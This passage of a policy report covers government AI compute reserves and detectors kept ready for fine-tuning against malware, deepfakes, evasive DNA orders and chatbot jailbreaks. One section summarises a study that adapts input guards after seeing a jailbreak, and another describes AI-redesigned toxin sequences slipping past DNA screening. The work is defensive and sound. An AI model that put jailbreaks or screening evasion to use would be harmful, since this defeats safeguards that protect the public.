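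Getting legal authority was a major obstacle. The participants thought agencies could solve technical problems fairly quickly with enough effort, but permission to join the reserve or share resources could take months, even in a crisis. That permission might require a new law or a presidential order. One agency said its private partnerships had been restricted by trouble over intellectual property indemnification, which determines who bears the cost of a legal claim. Agencies that must publish their data also expected trouble working with companies that must keep theirs private.

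The participants did not settle what the reserve was for. Some uses would help people run an emergency response, such as planning evacuation routes, while others would support research, such as predicting the effects of volcanic ash on the atmosphere. The participants also did not agree on how large a crisis had to be to justify activating the reserve. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had more than a dozen declared emergencies open at the time, and nobody wanted to activate it for all of them.

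The exercise is weak evidence about cyber defence. Neither scenario involved an attacker, CISA did not take part, and the organisers left industry for a later event. But the finding about legal authority probably applies to cyber defence too, because a cyber reserve would have to share more sensitive data, and share it faster.

The pilot office appears to have done little in public since. NITRD, the programme that sponsored the exercise, lists the office's members as the Defense Department, the Army, the Energy Department and its Office of Science, the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and NITRD's own coordination office. In February 2026, the latest activity listed was a workshop held on 4 and 5 March 2025. It is unclear whether the office is still operating, and the full reserve described in the blueprint seems not to have been set up.

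### Government compute in 2026

By the spring of 2026, American officials were worried about a shortage of AI chips, mostly for intelligence and military work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report from May, describes a secret $9 billion request for chips so that intelligence agencies could run the latest models. The administration was also moving $800 million from other budgets to get some capacity sooner.

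It is unclear whether Congress has approved the $9 billion. In July, the House intelligence committee approved a bill that would greatly increase funding for access to frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. But an authorisation bill sets policy and spending limits, and Congress normally provides the money in a separate act. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*, from November, reports that the main intelligence budget for fiscal 2026 was $78.1 billion, $3.8 billion below the request, but the totals include no separate figure for chips.

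The Pentagon asked for much more. Its AI Arsenal plan would spend $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027 on government-owned data centres secure enough for highly classified work, and on the first machines to fill them (DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*). The request included mandatory funds from a proposed $350 billion package that Congress would pass separately from the normal defence budget. In June, the House Appropriations Committee called that way of paying for major defence purchases "risky and uncoordinated" (MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*). Planners should not count on these data centres until Congress provides the money.

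In a letter to congressional leaders on 26 May, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff for running frontier models. He compares it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the emergency stock of oil that the US government keeps against disruptions in supply. He argues that models improve within months while new computing capacity takes much longer to build. This is the timing test from the previous section, and his reasoning about timing is sound. But OpenAI sells the models that would run on these machines, so it benefits if the government buys more machines. The petroleum comparison is also imperfect, because oil keeps its value in storage far better than chips do.

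Lehane's best example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the machine was already in place, the laboratory could run OpenAI's o3 model securely when o3 was near the frontier. Researchers used it for national security work, so the example shows the value of having a machine ready but is little evidence about defence against AI-enabled attacks.

In August, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a US think tank, proposed something closer to a true reserve. Andreas Theodoropoulos, who presents the idea, wants the Pentagon to negotiate access to commercial data centres and certify them in peacetime, then convert them to classified work in a war. He bases the plan on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which lets the military call on commercial aircraft in an emergency.

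He bases his case on military demand. In the first 38 days of the American operation against Iran in 2026, the armed forces used an AI-assisted system called Maven to find and strike targets. Classified workloads rose by 89% in a month, and the amount of text the models processed each day rose about 45-fold. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, called compute a bottleneck after the same operation.

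These proposals are therefore mainly about ordinary military and intelligence use. Cyber defenders might get some time on the new machines, but during a war, when a large cyberattack is also more likely, they would compete with commanders who need the same machines. Unless a written rule guarantees defenders a share, a government should treat military compute and a defensive reserve as separate.

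### Idle, interruptible or commercial machines

To have computing power in an emergency, a government can keep machines idle until then, interrupt routine work on machines it already uses, or buy the right to use commercial machines.

Idle machines can be used at once without interrupting anyone else's work. In an opinion article for The Hill, *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (QOSHE, 2026), Space Force major Katherine Carroll objects that idle machines would cost enormous sums between crises and compete with commercial buyers for scarce chips. There might still be too few of them when a crisis came.

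Interruptible machines can do other useful work until they are needed. The pandemic consortium worked this way, and its members had to accept delays to other research. The machines also have to be suitable for running AI models. Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* reports that Sandia National Laboratories, which helps maintain the American nuclear arsenal, is struggling to find chips for high-precision physics simulations because manufacturers now design mainly for AI. AI work doesn't benefit from that precision in the same way. A government can't assume that a computer bought for weather or nuclear simulations will run a large language model well, and a reserve should count only machines on which staff have tested the chosen model.

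Emergency rights give access to far more machines than most governments could buy. Security is the main difficulty for military use, because classified work normally has to run in physically separate buildings with strict controls on staff. Carroll suggests running it on commercial machines in emergencies, with software controls that keep other users out and erase the data afterwards. She accepts that such controls are not foolproof but thinks the risk may be worth taking if using these machines cuts the time to retrain a model from weeks to days. Much cyber defence would need less protection. For example, searching published code for flaws involves no classified data, although the results need guarding until the patches are out.

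In an emergency, most of a provider's chips may already be reserved for customers who have paid for them, so it also matters whose work the provider would stop. Large providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI companies, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, which relays a Politico report from October. The article covers National Compute, a new company that is pooling capacity from several providers and planned to donate $100 million in computing credits to the government. The credits are for scientific research, and credits alone would not give a defender priority over other users.

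To compare costs, suppose that a government uses 10,000 **accelerators**, the specialised chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. Each is assumed to cost $3 an hour, including power and the building. A planner should replace this price with a current quotation. All the costs below are proportional to it.

Keeping 20% of the accelerators idle for a year costs:

2,000 × 8,760 hours × $3 = $52.6 million

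Using all 10,000 for a 30-day emergency costs:

10,000 × 720 hours × $3 = $21.6 million

The table compares the designs on the assumptions that such an emergency comes once every ten years on average and that a commercial provider charges a yearly retainer of 5% of the full rental price. The last column adds a tenth of the cost of one emergency to the yearly cost of readiness. The table leaves out something like the blueprint's office and platform, which every design would also need.

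| Design | Accelerators available | Yearly cost of readiness | Added cost of a 30-day emergency | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle machines | 2,000 | $52.6m | None | $52.6m |
| Interruptible machines | 10,000 | None | $21.6m in displaced work | $2.2m |
| Emergency commercial rights | 10,000 | $13.1m | $21.6m | $15.3m |

On these figures, the government spends about $526 million on idle time for every emergency, while renting the same 2,000 accelerators for 30 days would cost $4.3 million. The extra spending is justified only if having the machines immediately available prevents more than half a billion dollars of extra damage each time. That is possible in an attack on a national power grid, but only if the defenders succeed because of those machines.

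The interruptible design looks cheapest partly because the government has already paid for the machines. It works only if the government has 10,000 suitable accelerators and would want them anyway. Interrupting other work may also cost more or less than the rental price of the computing time it loses. A physics simulation can often run a month later with little harm, but a weather forecast can't.

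The blueprint's extra 20% falls between the first two designs. If the routine work on the 2,000 extra accelerators is worth 80% of what they cost, their net cost is $10.5 million a year instead of $52.6 million.

Whether 10,000 accelerators is the right number depends on the job. If checking a suspected flaw cost a defender about $1,000, as each of Epoch AI's Firefox attacks did, $21.6 million spent in an emergency would pay for about 21,600 checks. That would be a lot for one agency, but perhaps not for a whole country's critical software. Analysing a few simultaneous intrusions would need far fewer accelerators.

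For most governments, the best starting point is probably machines whose normal work can be interrupted, plus rights to commercial compute for overflow. A small set should run all the time so that the model stays installed and the staff stay in practice. At $3 an hour each, 100 accelerators cost about $2.6 million a year, and they could do patching work every day.

### How fast the hardware ages

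An AI chip can lose much of its usefulness while it still works. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Nvidia, the leading maker, typically releases a new one every year. By May 2026, American intelligence agencies without Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, released only the year before, could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Anthropic's Mythos model could still run on the previous generation, but less efficiently.

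An older chip may therefore suddenly be unable to run one company's new model while still running another's. It can also keep running any open-weight model that already works on it, so a defender who chooses models to suit the machines can keep them useful for longer. Replacing the chips is not simple, since Grace Blackwell machines need a great deal of electricity and specialised liquid cooling, which an older building may not have.

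The evidence on which models a chip can run doesn't give a resale value or a yearly rate of decline, so the half-life of the chip's usefulness has to be assumed. Under the formula in the previous section, if the hardware is needed once every ten years and the discount rate is 5%, a five-year half-life gives 52% of the expected benefit of hardware that never ages. A three-year half-life gives 39%, and a two-year half-life gives 30%.

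A commercial contract can avoid much of this loss by entitling the government to whatever machines the provider is using at the time, rather than to a particular chip that will become outdated. For the same reason, governments that build their own data centres should pay attention to power supply, cooling and security approval, which are slow to obtain and will probably outlast several generations of chips.

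### Models, staff and approvals

A defender cannot use chips without a model to run on them, people authorised to work with the data, and approval to put the software on the network. The National Science and Technology Council similarly concluded from the pandemic that advanced computers were not enough without expertise, software and relevant data.

American intelligence agencies have all of these problems. Their classified cloud runs in data centres that are physically separate from the public internet, and companies can't quickly convert commercial buildings to the same standard. Even if Congress had approved the $9 billion immediately, the new machines would have taken a long time to get running. Software also needs an authorisation to operate, the official permission to run a system on a government network, and DefenseScoop reports that Stanley's office was trying to speed these up.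 The Pentagon had already signed agreements with eight technology companies to put their AI on classified networks, but it still had to deal with the approvals and the shortage of capacity.

Experts may be harder to obtain. CSIS notes that there are relatively few technical AI experts and that almost all work in the private sector. A reserve can borrow some of them, but background checks for access to classified information take time. Before an emergency, the government should complete these checks and reach agreements on pay, liability and leave from the experts' usual jobs.

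The choice of model creates a different risk, as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, discovered in 2026. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use Anthropic's technology for "any lawful use", Anthropic refused, and during the dispute the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain threat. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* attributes the designation to Anthropic's corporate structure and foreign investors instead, but the New York Times account describes the argument over terms in more detail and draws on current and former officials.

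The NSA kept using Anthropic's model, Mythos, anyway. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised this because of the chip shortage. Mythos could run on the older chips the agencies had. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, so switching to ChatGPT would have required a new agreement as well as new machines. By late May, the government and Anthropic were finalising a contract that omitted the disputed language and banned using the model on Americans' data.

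In this case the supplier and the government found a way to continue, but a reserve should not depend on their doing so during an attack. Its owner could contract with two suppliers, test both models on the machines it has, and keep a vetted open-weight model that no supplier can withdraw. An open-weight model was enough for Hugging Face's log analysis.

The owner can use the timing test to decide what to arrange first. In the three months allowed in the previous section's example, a government might be able to rent chips if any are available. It probably could not have a new law, a secure building and a cleared team in place by then, so it has to arrange those first, even if it puts off buying most of the hardware.

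### Access schemes for vetted defenders

AI companies offer a partial alternative to a government reserve by giving trusted defenders access to models or features that they withhold from the public. The company supplies both the model and the compute. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is part of Daybreak, a wider effort to improve how developers build and protect software. Lehane says the programme gives organisations with verified responsibilities for defence access to the company's most advanced cyber models. Such access could let defenders avoid the refusals that Hugging Face's investigators encountered.

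Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives 50 selected partners access to Claude Mythos to search for software flaws. The Next Web reports that the project found more than 10,000 critical flaws in one month. This suggests a small group with early access can find flaws much faster than seemed possible a few years ago. The figure doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers could have used in practice, or how many the partners had fixed.

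Fixing software flaws may well take longer than finding them. If an engineer needed a day to confirm and repair each of 10,000 flaws, the job would take about 45 person-years at 220 working days a year. Models can do some of that work, but somebody still has to decide which flaws matter most and check that a patch doesn't break a hospital's or a water company's systems. Brackett (2026) notes in *Supply chain* that CISA and the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of software flaws, have backlogs and funding problems. More compute would add to the backlog unless the government also paid for people to clear it.

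Access schemes suit defenders who can join early and are allowed to send their data to outside machines. They are much cheaper for the government than owning accelerators, and the AI company keeps the model up to date. But in an emergency, when many other defenders are also asking for help, a vetted hospital may still have to wait to use the model. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that demand for chips has caused outages of Anthropic's Claude chatbot and at times forced the company to limit use during peak hours. A government could reduce the risk of delay by paying for guaranteed capacity, with the maximum waiting time written into the contract.

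The schemes also let the companies choose which defenders get access. Glasswing's 50 places can't cover every water utility and town council, and a small organisation may not know that it needs access until it is under attack. CISA or a similar agency could hold access for these organisations and run the model for them, if it had already agreed with them how they would send their data.

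## Pre-trained detection models awaiting fine-tuning

A detector is a model that scores an item, such as a video, a program or a request to a chatbot, for how likely it is to be fake or malicious. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If its owner has trained a general detector in advance, fine-tuning it for a new attack requires reserved compute only briefly. Labelled samples of the attack are much harder to get than compute, so most of the useful preparation concerns how to obtain them.

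### Why a stored detector loses accuracy

**Drift** is the loss of a detector's accuracy as the things it must detect change. Attackers cause some of it on purpose. *Trident* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software, describes how developers of such software submit early versions to public scanning services, read the results and change the code until nothing detects it. Legitimate software also changes, which can reduce a detector's accuracy just as much.

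The underlying cause is a change in the data. *CITADEL* (2025), another malware paper, treats an item's measurable features X and its true label Y as draws from a joint probability distribution P_t(X, Y) at time t. The data have changed if, for some pair of dates,

P_t₁(X, Y) ≠ P_t₂(X, Y)

This can happen because the features change, as when a new video generator leaves different traces in its output. It can also happen because the same features come to mean something else, as when legitimate apps start using a phone function that only malware used before.

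Researchers can easily miss drift if they test a detector in the usual way, by shuffling all their samples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. Malware comes in families of close variants, so a random split puts variants of the same program in both the training and test sets. The detector then scores higher because it has already seen close relatives of the programs it is tested on. A split by date trains the detector only on older samples and tests it only on newer ones, including families that did not exist at training time, which it will also face in use.

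Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, used 129,000 Android apps to argue that this mistake and others had inflated published results. The extended version by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, covers 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware caught):

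F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from each later month without retraining. Drebin is a fairly simple statistical model, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features. The table gives each detector's average monthly F1 by year, next to its score on a random split of the whole dataset.

| Detector | Random split | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
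|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

In the first quarter of 2017, both detectors' F1 scores fell below half their level in the first quarter of 2015. If F1 is a fair measure of how useful the detectors were, they became half as useful in a little over two years.

That figure does not apply to other kinds of malware. Kan and colleagues also trained a detector on three months of Windows programs, and its F1 averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months. The F1 of a detector for malicious PDF files averaged 0.97, but over only ten weeks in 2012. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and PDF files change more slowly than phone apps.

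A fair test needs more than a split by date. The benign and malicious samples must come from the same months, or the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test set also needs a realistic share of malware. When Kan and colleagues tested the same version of Drebin on a set that was 90% malware instead of 10%, its F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.80.

An owner can also look for drift before the detector fails. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) tests whether each feature is still associated with the same class, malware or benign software. A feature scores +1 if it is significantly associated with the same class in both the training data and the new data, −1 if the association has reversed or is significant in only one of the two sets, and 0 if there is no clear association in either. The average over all features is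 a stability score, which correlates with how well detectors perform. This would suit a detector held in reserve, which has no daily alarms to learn from, but someone still has to label a batch of recent samples.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that smaller batches can reveal a change sooner but give noisier results, so an owner who checks weekly should expect more false signs of drift than one who checks quarterly.

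### Preparing the detector step by step

The owner first chooses a base model, and can do all of this work in advance. A newer type of model is not necessarily a safer choice. The 2018 study found that a neural network stayed accurate for longer than simpler detectors, but Kan and colleagues found almost no difference over four years of testing. The owner should also run a trial on an old attack to check that the model can be fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, one image detector in the deepfake tests described below labelled everything fake.

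The owner next builds a test set ordered by date. This means collecting honest and malicious items with reliable dates, keeping the newest out of training, and adding more every month. The test set should cover the conditions in which the detector will be used, such as compressed video and speech in several languages. Only the samples of the new attack can't be collected in advance.

Those samples will come from whichever organisation is attacked first, perhaps a bank, a hospital or a social media company. An agreement signed beforehand can settle what that organisation will send, how quickly, and how the detector's owner will protect personal data. It should also name the people who will label the samples. These labellers need a written guide and some practice. Some samples are dangerous in themselves, so the agreement may have to limit who can see them.

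The owner can write the fine-tuning software and practise using it in advance, so that only the final run is left for the emergency. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes two ways to update a detector. A warm start continues training the existing model on the new labels, while a cold start discards it and trains a new one on all the data. A cold start needs the old training data, so the owner must store that data as well as the model.

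Fine-tuning changes the detector's scores, so the owner has to set the alarm threshold again. The owner usually does this by running the detector on items known to be honest and picking the threshold that gives a tolerable number of false alarms. In advance, managers can collect the honest items and decide how many alarms the staff can check in a day.

Before deployment, the owner should test the detector on a generator or malware family that was absent from its training. Holding back individual samples from a source used in training isn't enough, because the detector may have learned the traces of the tool that made them. The owner can rehearse this test by leaving one known generator out of training at a time. In an emergency, the owner could use samples from a second source of the same attack for this test.

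Deploying the detector means connecting it to live systems. Engineers can build and test that connection early, then run the detector on real traffic without acting on its alarms. This trial would reveal problems such as slow processing or unreadable files.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a video, audio recording or image made or altered with AI. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee et al., 2025) tested detectors on material that people found online in 2024 and flagged as suspicious, mostly through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. A team of seven labelled the collection, which has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages.

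The main performance measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Nine open-source detectors had scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on the older test sets their developers used, but scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on the 2024 material.

Chandra and colleagues then fine-tuned each detector on 60% of the material and tested it on the other 40%. The table shows the range across three detectors for each medium. The scores before fine-tuning are for the whole collection.

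| Medium | Material for fine-tuning | AUC before | AUC after | Best accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | About 34 hours | 0.43–0.58 | 0.88–0.92 | 86% |
| Video | About 27 hours | 0.50–0.63 | 0.56–0.82 | 75% |
| Images | About 1,200 images | 0.52–0.56 | 0.56–0.73 | 69% |

Audio detectors recovered most of their lost performance, but image detectors recovered little, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to the small number of images. The audio result may be inflated because the team used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. The gains for all three media may also overstate how much fine-tuning would help against a new attack. If the same generators produced items in both parts of the collection, as seems likely, fine-tuning had already exposed the detectors to their traces.

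Before fine-tuning, two of the video detectors were about 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the type of generator behind OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos. Fine-tuning reduced the gap to about 5%. But the detectors still did badly when only some of the faces in a video were fake, and the audio detectors missed many more fakes when there was background music, which an attacker can add in seconds.

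The best commercial detectors reached 89% accuracy on audio, 82% on images and 78% on video, all below the 90% that Chandra and colleagues take as a low estimate of trained human analysts' accuracy. They suspect that the commercial detectors did better than open-source ones mainly because of better training data, since the fine-tuned open-source audio and video models came close to matching them.

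*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) tests the effect of constantly refreshing a detector's training data. Miyachi and Uys evaluate a detector made by their own company, BitMind. The company builds it from the results of a competition in which some participants supply fakes from new generators and others submit detectors. On fakes from generators that were not in the oldest version's training data, newer versions raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The newer versions may have been trained on fakes from those generators, so the gain measures the value of fresh data and provides little evidence of how well a detector works on generators missing from its training data.

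Miyachi and Uys also report AUCs of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video on the 2024 collection, slightly above the best commercial detectors Chandra and colleagues tested. But they used a version of the detector from April 2026, which is newer than the fakes, so by the standard of the malware studies they tested it on past data. Their AUCs are useful mainly because they also report a weaker result. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of genuine videos, the detector caught only 24% of the fakes.

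### Malicious code

Malware studies give the best evidence on how many samples an owner needs, because researchers have repeated the updates month after month. Kan and colleagues ranked each month's new apps by the uncertainty of the detector's predictions, labelled the apps with the most uncertain predictions, and retrained the detector. This approach, called active learning, focuses analysts' time on the apps that are likely to improve the detector most.

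The next table shows F1 averaged over the four test years. Its last column is based on an assumed rate of 80 apps labelled by hand per day. Kan and colleagues take this estimate for an average company from earlier work.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels per month | F1, Drebin | F1, DeepDrebin | Days of labelling per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1% | 42 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
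| 5% | 209 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 419 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 5.2 |
| 25% | 1,049 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 13 |
| All | 4,198 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 52 |

Labelling 1% of the apps takes about half a day's work a month and gives nearly half of the improvement that comes from labelling all of them. Labelling 25% gives about 90% of that improvement. Labelling all of them would take 52 working days a month, which is more than an average company can manage.

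An owner who can't label anything might instead have the detector set uncertain apps aside for a person to check later. Kan and colleagues also tried this with Drebin, which set aside 29,391 apps over four years, but its average F1 rose only to 0.54. Labelling 1,993 apps over the same period raised the average F1 to 0.63.

Automatic labels can reduce the work further. Minnei and colleagues have experts label the uncertain samples, retrain the detector, and then let the improved detector label the samples it is confident about. They then train it again on both sets. Retraining comes before automatic labelling because an out-of-date detector would make more mistakes, and the next version would learn from them. On Android and Windows malware, this method matched the performance of full labelling with up to 90% fewer manual labels.

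These results are for ordinary change in malware over time. Detection is harder when an attacker who knows how the detector works alters a program to evade it. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* notes that methods for updating detectors have generally ignored such deliberate evasion.

### DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom DNA from specialised companies, most of which use software to screen orders for similarity to known dangerous sequences. AI protein-design tools can make this screening less reliable by rewriting a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its predicted shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same.

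In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker used AI to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer. When they sent the sequences to four DNA companies to test their screening, virtually all the sequences passed, according to a 2025 article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Wittmann, Horvitz and a larger group then worked with the makers of screening software to patch their tools. They published the results in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the patched tools detected on average 97% of the redesigned sequences that computer analysis had rated most likely to work.

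The patches are a real example of defenders adapting a detector to a new AI capability before anyone is known to have used it for harm, although they updated existing software, so this isn't a pure case of fine-tuning a stored model. The project also gives a rough idea of how long such adaptation can take. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the work, lists a first technical report dated 27 October 2023, about 23 months before the paper in *Science*. The companies installed patches during the project, so the fix took less time.

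In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the patched tools would still work if a customer ordered a redesigned gene in short pieces. They cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments and ran them through four tools. Two worked well without further changes on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA). The third missed too many dangerous fragments and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but upgraded versions of both did better. American guidance recommended screening fragments of 200 nucleotides or longer, with the minimum falling to 50 by October 2026.

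The test was easier than it sounds, because it included only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length. Several members of the team also work for companies that make or use screening software. Still, laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that current design tools may be unable to make a protein that still functions and is different enough to get past the patched software.

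Wittmann and colleagues expect this to change as the design tools improve, because any method based on similarity will fail once a working protein has little in common with a known one, and more samples wouldn't fix that. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes screening sequences by what they do, starting with toxins as the easiest case, but Wittmann and colleagues say that no such system is ready for use. A reserve should therefore include some work on a replacement method as well as plans to update the current one.

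### Misuse of language models

Developers often put a smaller model, called an input guard, in front of a chatbot to block harmful requests. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a harmful answer despite such safeguards. Since no guard stops every jailbreak, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how well a guard could adapt after seeing a new jailbreak.

Peng and colleagues used six known jailbreak techniques and gave the defence one successful example of each. Another language model wrote about 1,000 variations on each example. They then fine-tuned the guard on these variations together with harmless requests, and set the threshold to keep the overall refusal rate unchanged.

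Averaged over three chatbots, the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques fell by 99.6%. For modified versions of the techniques, which the guard had not seen, it fell by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. When the guard had one real example and no generated variations, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it had all the variations.

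These are impressive results from a single example, but the test covered only modified versions of known techniques. It also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which in practice depends on monitoring and on people reporting what they find. Peng and colleagues add that the approach works best when misuse takes many attempts. If one answer could cause a catastrophe, adapting after the first success is too late. They also warn that attackers who know the method may design jailbreaks around it.

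The method suits hosted models, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the guard out. Even for hosted models, testing a guard on everyday harmless requests doesn't fully measure how much it hinders users. The test set should also include requests from defenders, such as those from Hugging Face's investigators that hosted models refused.

### How much fine-tuning recovers, and how fast

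The number of samples needed varies widely. One example per technique was enough for the input guard because a language model could write realistic variations. For Android malware, labelling about 40 well-chosen samples a month recovered nearly half of the lost performance, and labelling about 1,000 a month recovered 90%. Audio detectors improved from chance level to fairly good with 34 hours of recordings, but 1,200 images barely improved image detectors. A planner should try the method on a past attack before relying on any of these figures.

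The studies measure accuracy and the number of labels, but not the time from first sample to working detector, so that time has to be estimated. Suppose an owner needs 1,000 labelled samples. At 80 a day, labelling takes 12.5 working days. If collecting the samples takes a week, fine-tuning two days and testing another week, the detector is ready in about five weeks, within the three months available in the earlier example.

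The estimate assumes that a data agreement is already in place. More analysts could speed up the labelling, and generated samples might replace some of it, but neither helps if the organisation under attack isn't allowed to share its files.

### False alarms in a million items

A detector that looks accurate in a test can still be almost useless for scanning large amounts of ordinary material. The reason is the base rate, the share of scanned items that really are fake. If the base rate is π, the detector catches a share r of the fakes, and it raises false alarms on a share f of the genuine items, then the share of alarms that are correct is:

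πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The BitMind video detector catches 24% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real videos. If a platform used it to scan a million videos, 1,000 of them fake, it would catch 240 fakes, miss 760 and raise 9,990 false alarms. Only 2.3% of its alarms would be correct. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take one person about 107 eight-hour days.

The next table shows the same detector at other base rates.

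| Fakes in a million videos | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 24,000 | 9,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 2,400 | 9,900 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 240 | 9,990 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 2 or 3 | 10,000 | 0.02% |

If 1,000 of the million videos were fake, half the alarms would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged about one genuine video in 4,200 while still catching 24% of the fakes. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more fakes through, so a detector like this one would probably fall well short of that.

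The calculation assumes that the detector performs as well on everyday videos as it did on the 2024 collection, where many of the genuine items were hard to judge. It may do better, but the main conclusion would hold even with a fairly large improvement, because genuine videos vastly outnumber fakes.

It is more practical to scan only material that is already under suspicion, such as videos that users have reported. If 10% of those are fake, the table's first row applies. Even without this filtering, Android app stores are closer to that row, since the estimates that Kan and colleagues collected put malware at between 6% and 16% of apps.

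DNA companies face the same difficulty. The review *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, the leading tool for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated similarity to a dangerous sequence. An expert has to check each false match before the company can fill the order.

### What to put on the shelf

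An owner could store a finished detector, a base model with the software to fine-tune it, or just the data agreements and tests. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume the owner has rehearsed.

| What the owner stores | Time until it is usable | Work left for the emergency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Hours or days | Set the threshold and connect the detector | Accuracy falls as attacks change |
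| Base model and training software, with data agreements | About five weeks | Collect and label samples, fine-tune, test | Too slow for the first wave of an attack |
| Data agreements and tests only | Five weeks plus the time to choose a model and set up the software | Everything except finding the data | Needs skilled engineers at short notice |

Besides being faster to deploy, a finished detector that has been kept private should escape some of the deliberate evasion that *Trident* describes, because attackers can't tune their malware against a detector they have never been able to query. This protection starts to weaken once the detector is in use. It also doesn't help with changes in legitimate software or with new generators, so a detector trained three years ago may perform poorly on its first day of use.

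Data agreements and dated tests are the best value for most owners. They are slow to arrange, cheap to keep, and useful whichever model turns out to be best. An owner who has them can test a commercial detector and buy it if it works. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the advantage of commercial detectors comes from training data, which also suggests that the data are worth more than the model.

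Whether to add a base model and training software depends on who would do the work. An organisation with machine-learning engineers can probably set these up in a week or two, and would benefit from starting with a newer model. A health ministry without such staff should have a contractor build and rehearse the whole process beforehand. Either could keep an older finished detector as a stopgap for the first few weeks, if a recent test shows it is still better than nothing.

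### Whether provenance marking makes detection unnecessary

Some people would rather mark content at its source than detect fakes. An AI company can put a watermark, a visible or hidden signal, in everything its models produce. A camera maker or news agency can attach a digital signature showing where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. Checking a mark takes few resources and, if the scheme is well designed, produces very few false alarms. It also avoids much of the problem of drift, because the checker looks for a known signal instead of guessing from traces.

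Watermarking catches some fakes. Chandra and colleagues used watermarks as one clue that a video came from a diffusion model, so at least some of the AI-made videos in circulation still carried them. But attackers can run an open-weight generator with the watermarking removed, or try to damage the mark by cropping or re-recording the file. People who don't intend to deceive are the most likely to leave a watermark in place.

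Signing genuine content avoids this weakness where everyone is expected to sign. A bank can tell its staff to ignore any payment instruction without a valid signature, however convincing the voice on the phone. The rule can't work for a bystander's video of an explosion, because most genuine videos have no signature either. Marking is also little help against malware, whose makers have no reason to label it.

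Even with marking, a detector would still have to find the fakes that marks don't identify. Suppose that marks identify 600 of the 1,000 fakes in the earlier example. The detector then has to find the other 400 among the same 999,000 genuine videos. It catches 96 of those fakes and still raises 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The 400 fakes probably include most of those made by people who took care to hide the videos' origin.

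## Licensing rules drafted before they are needed

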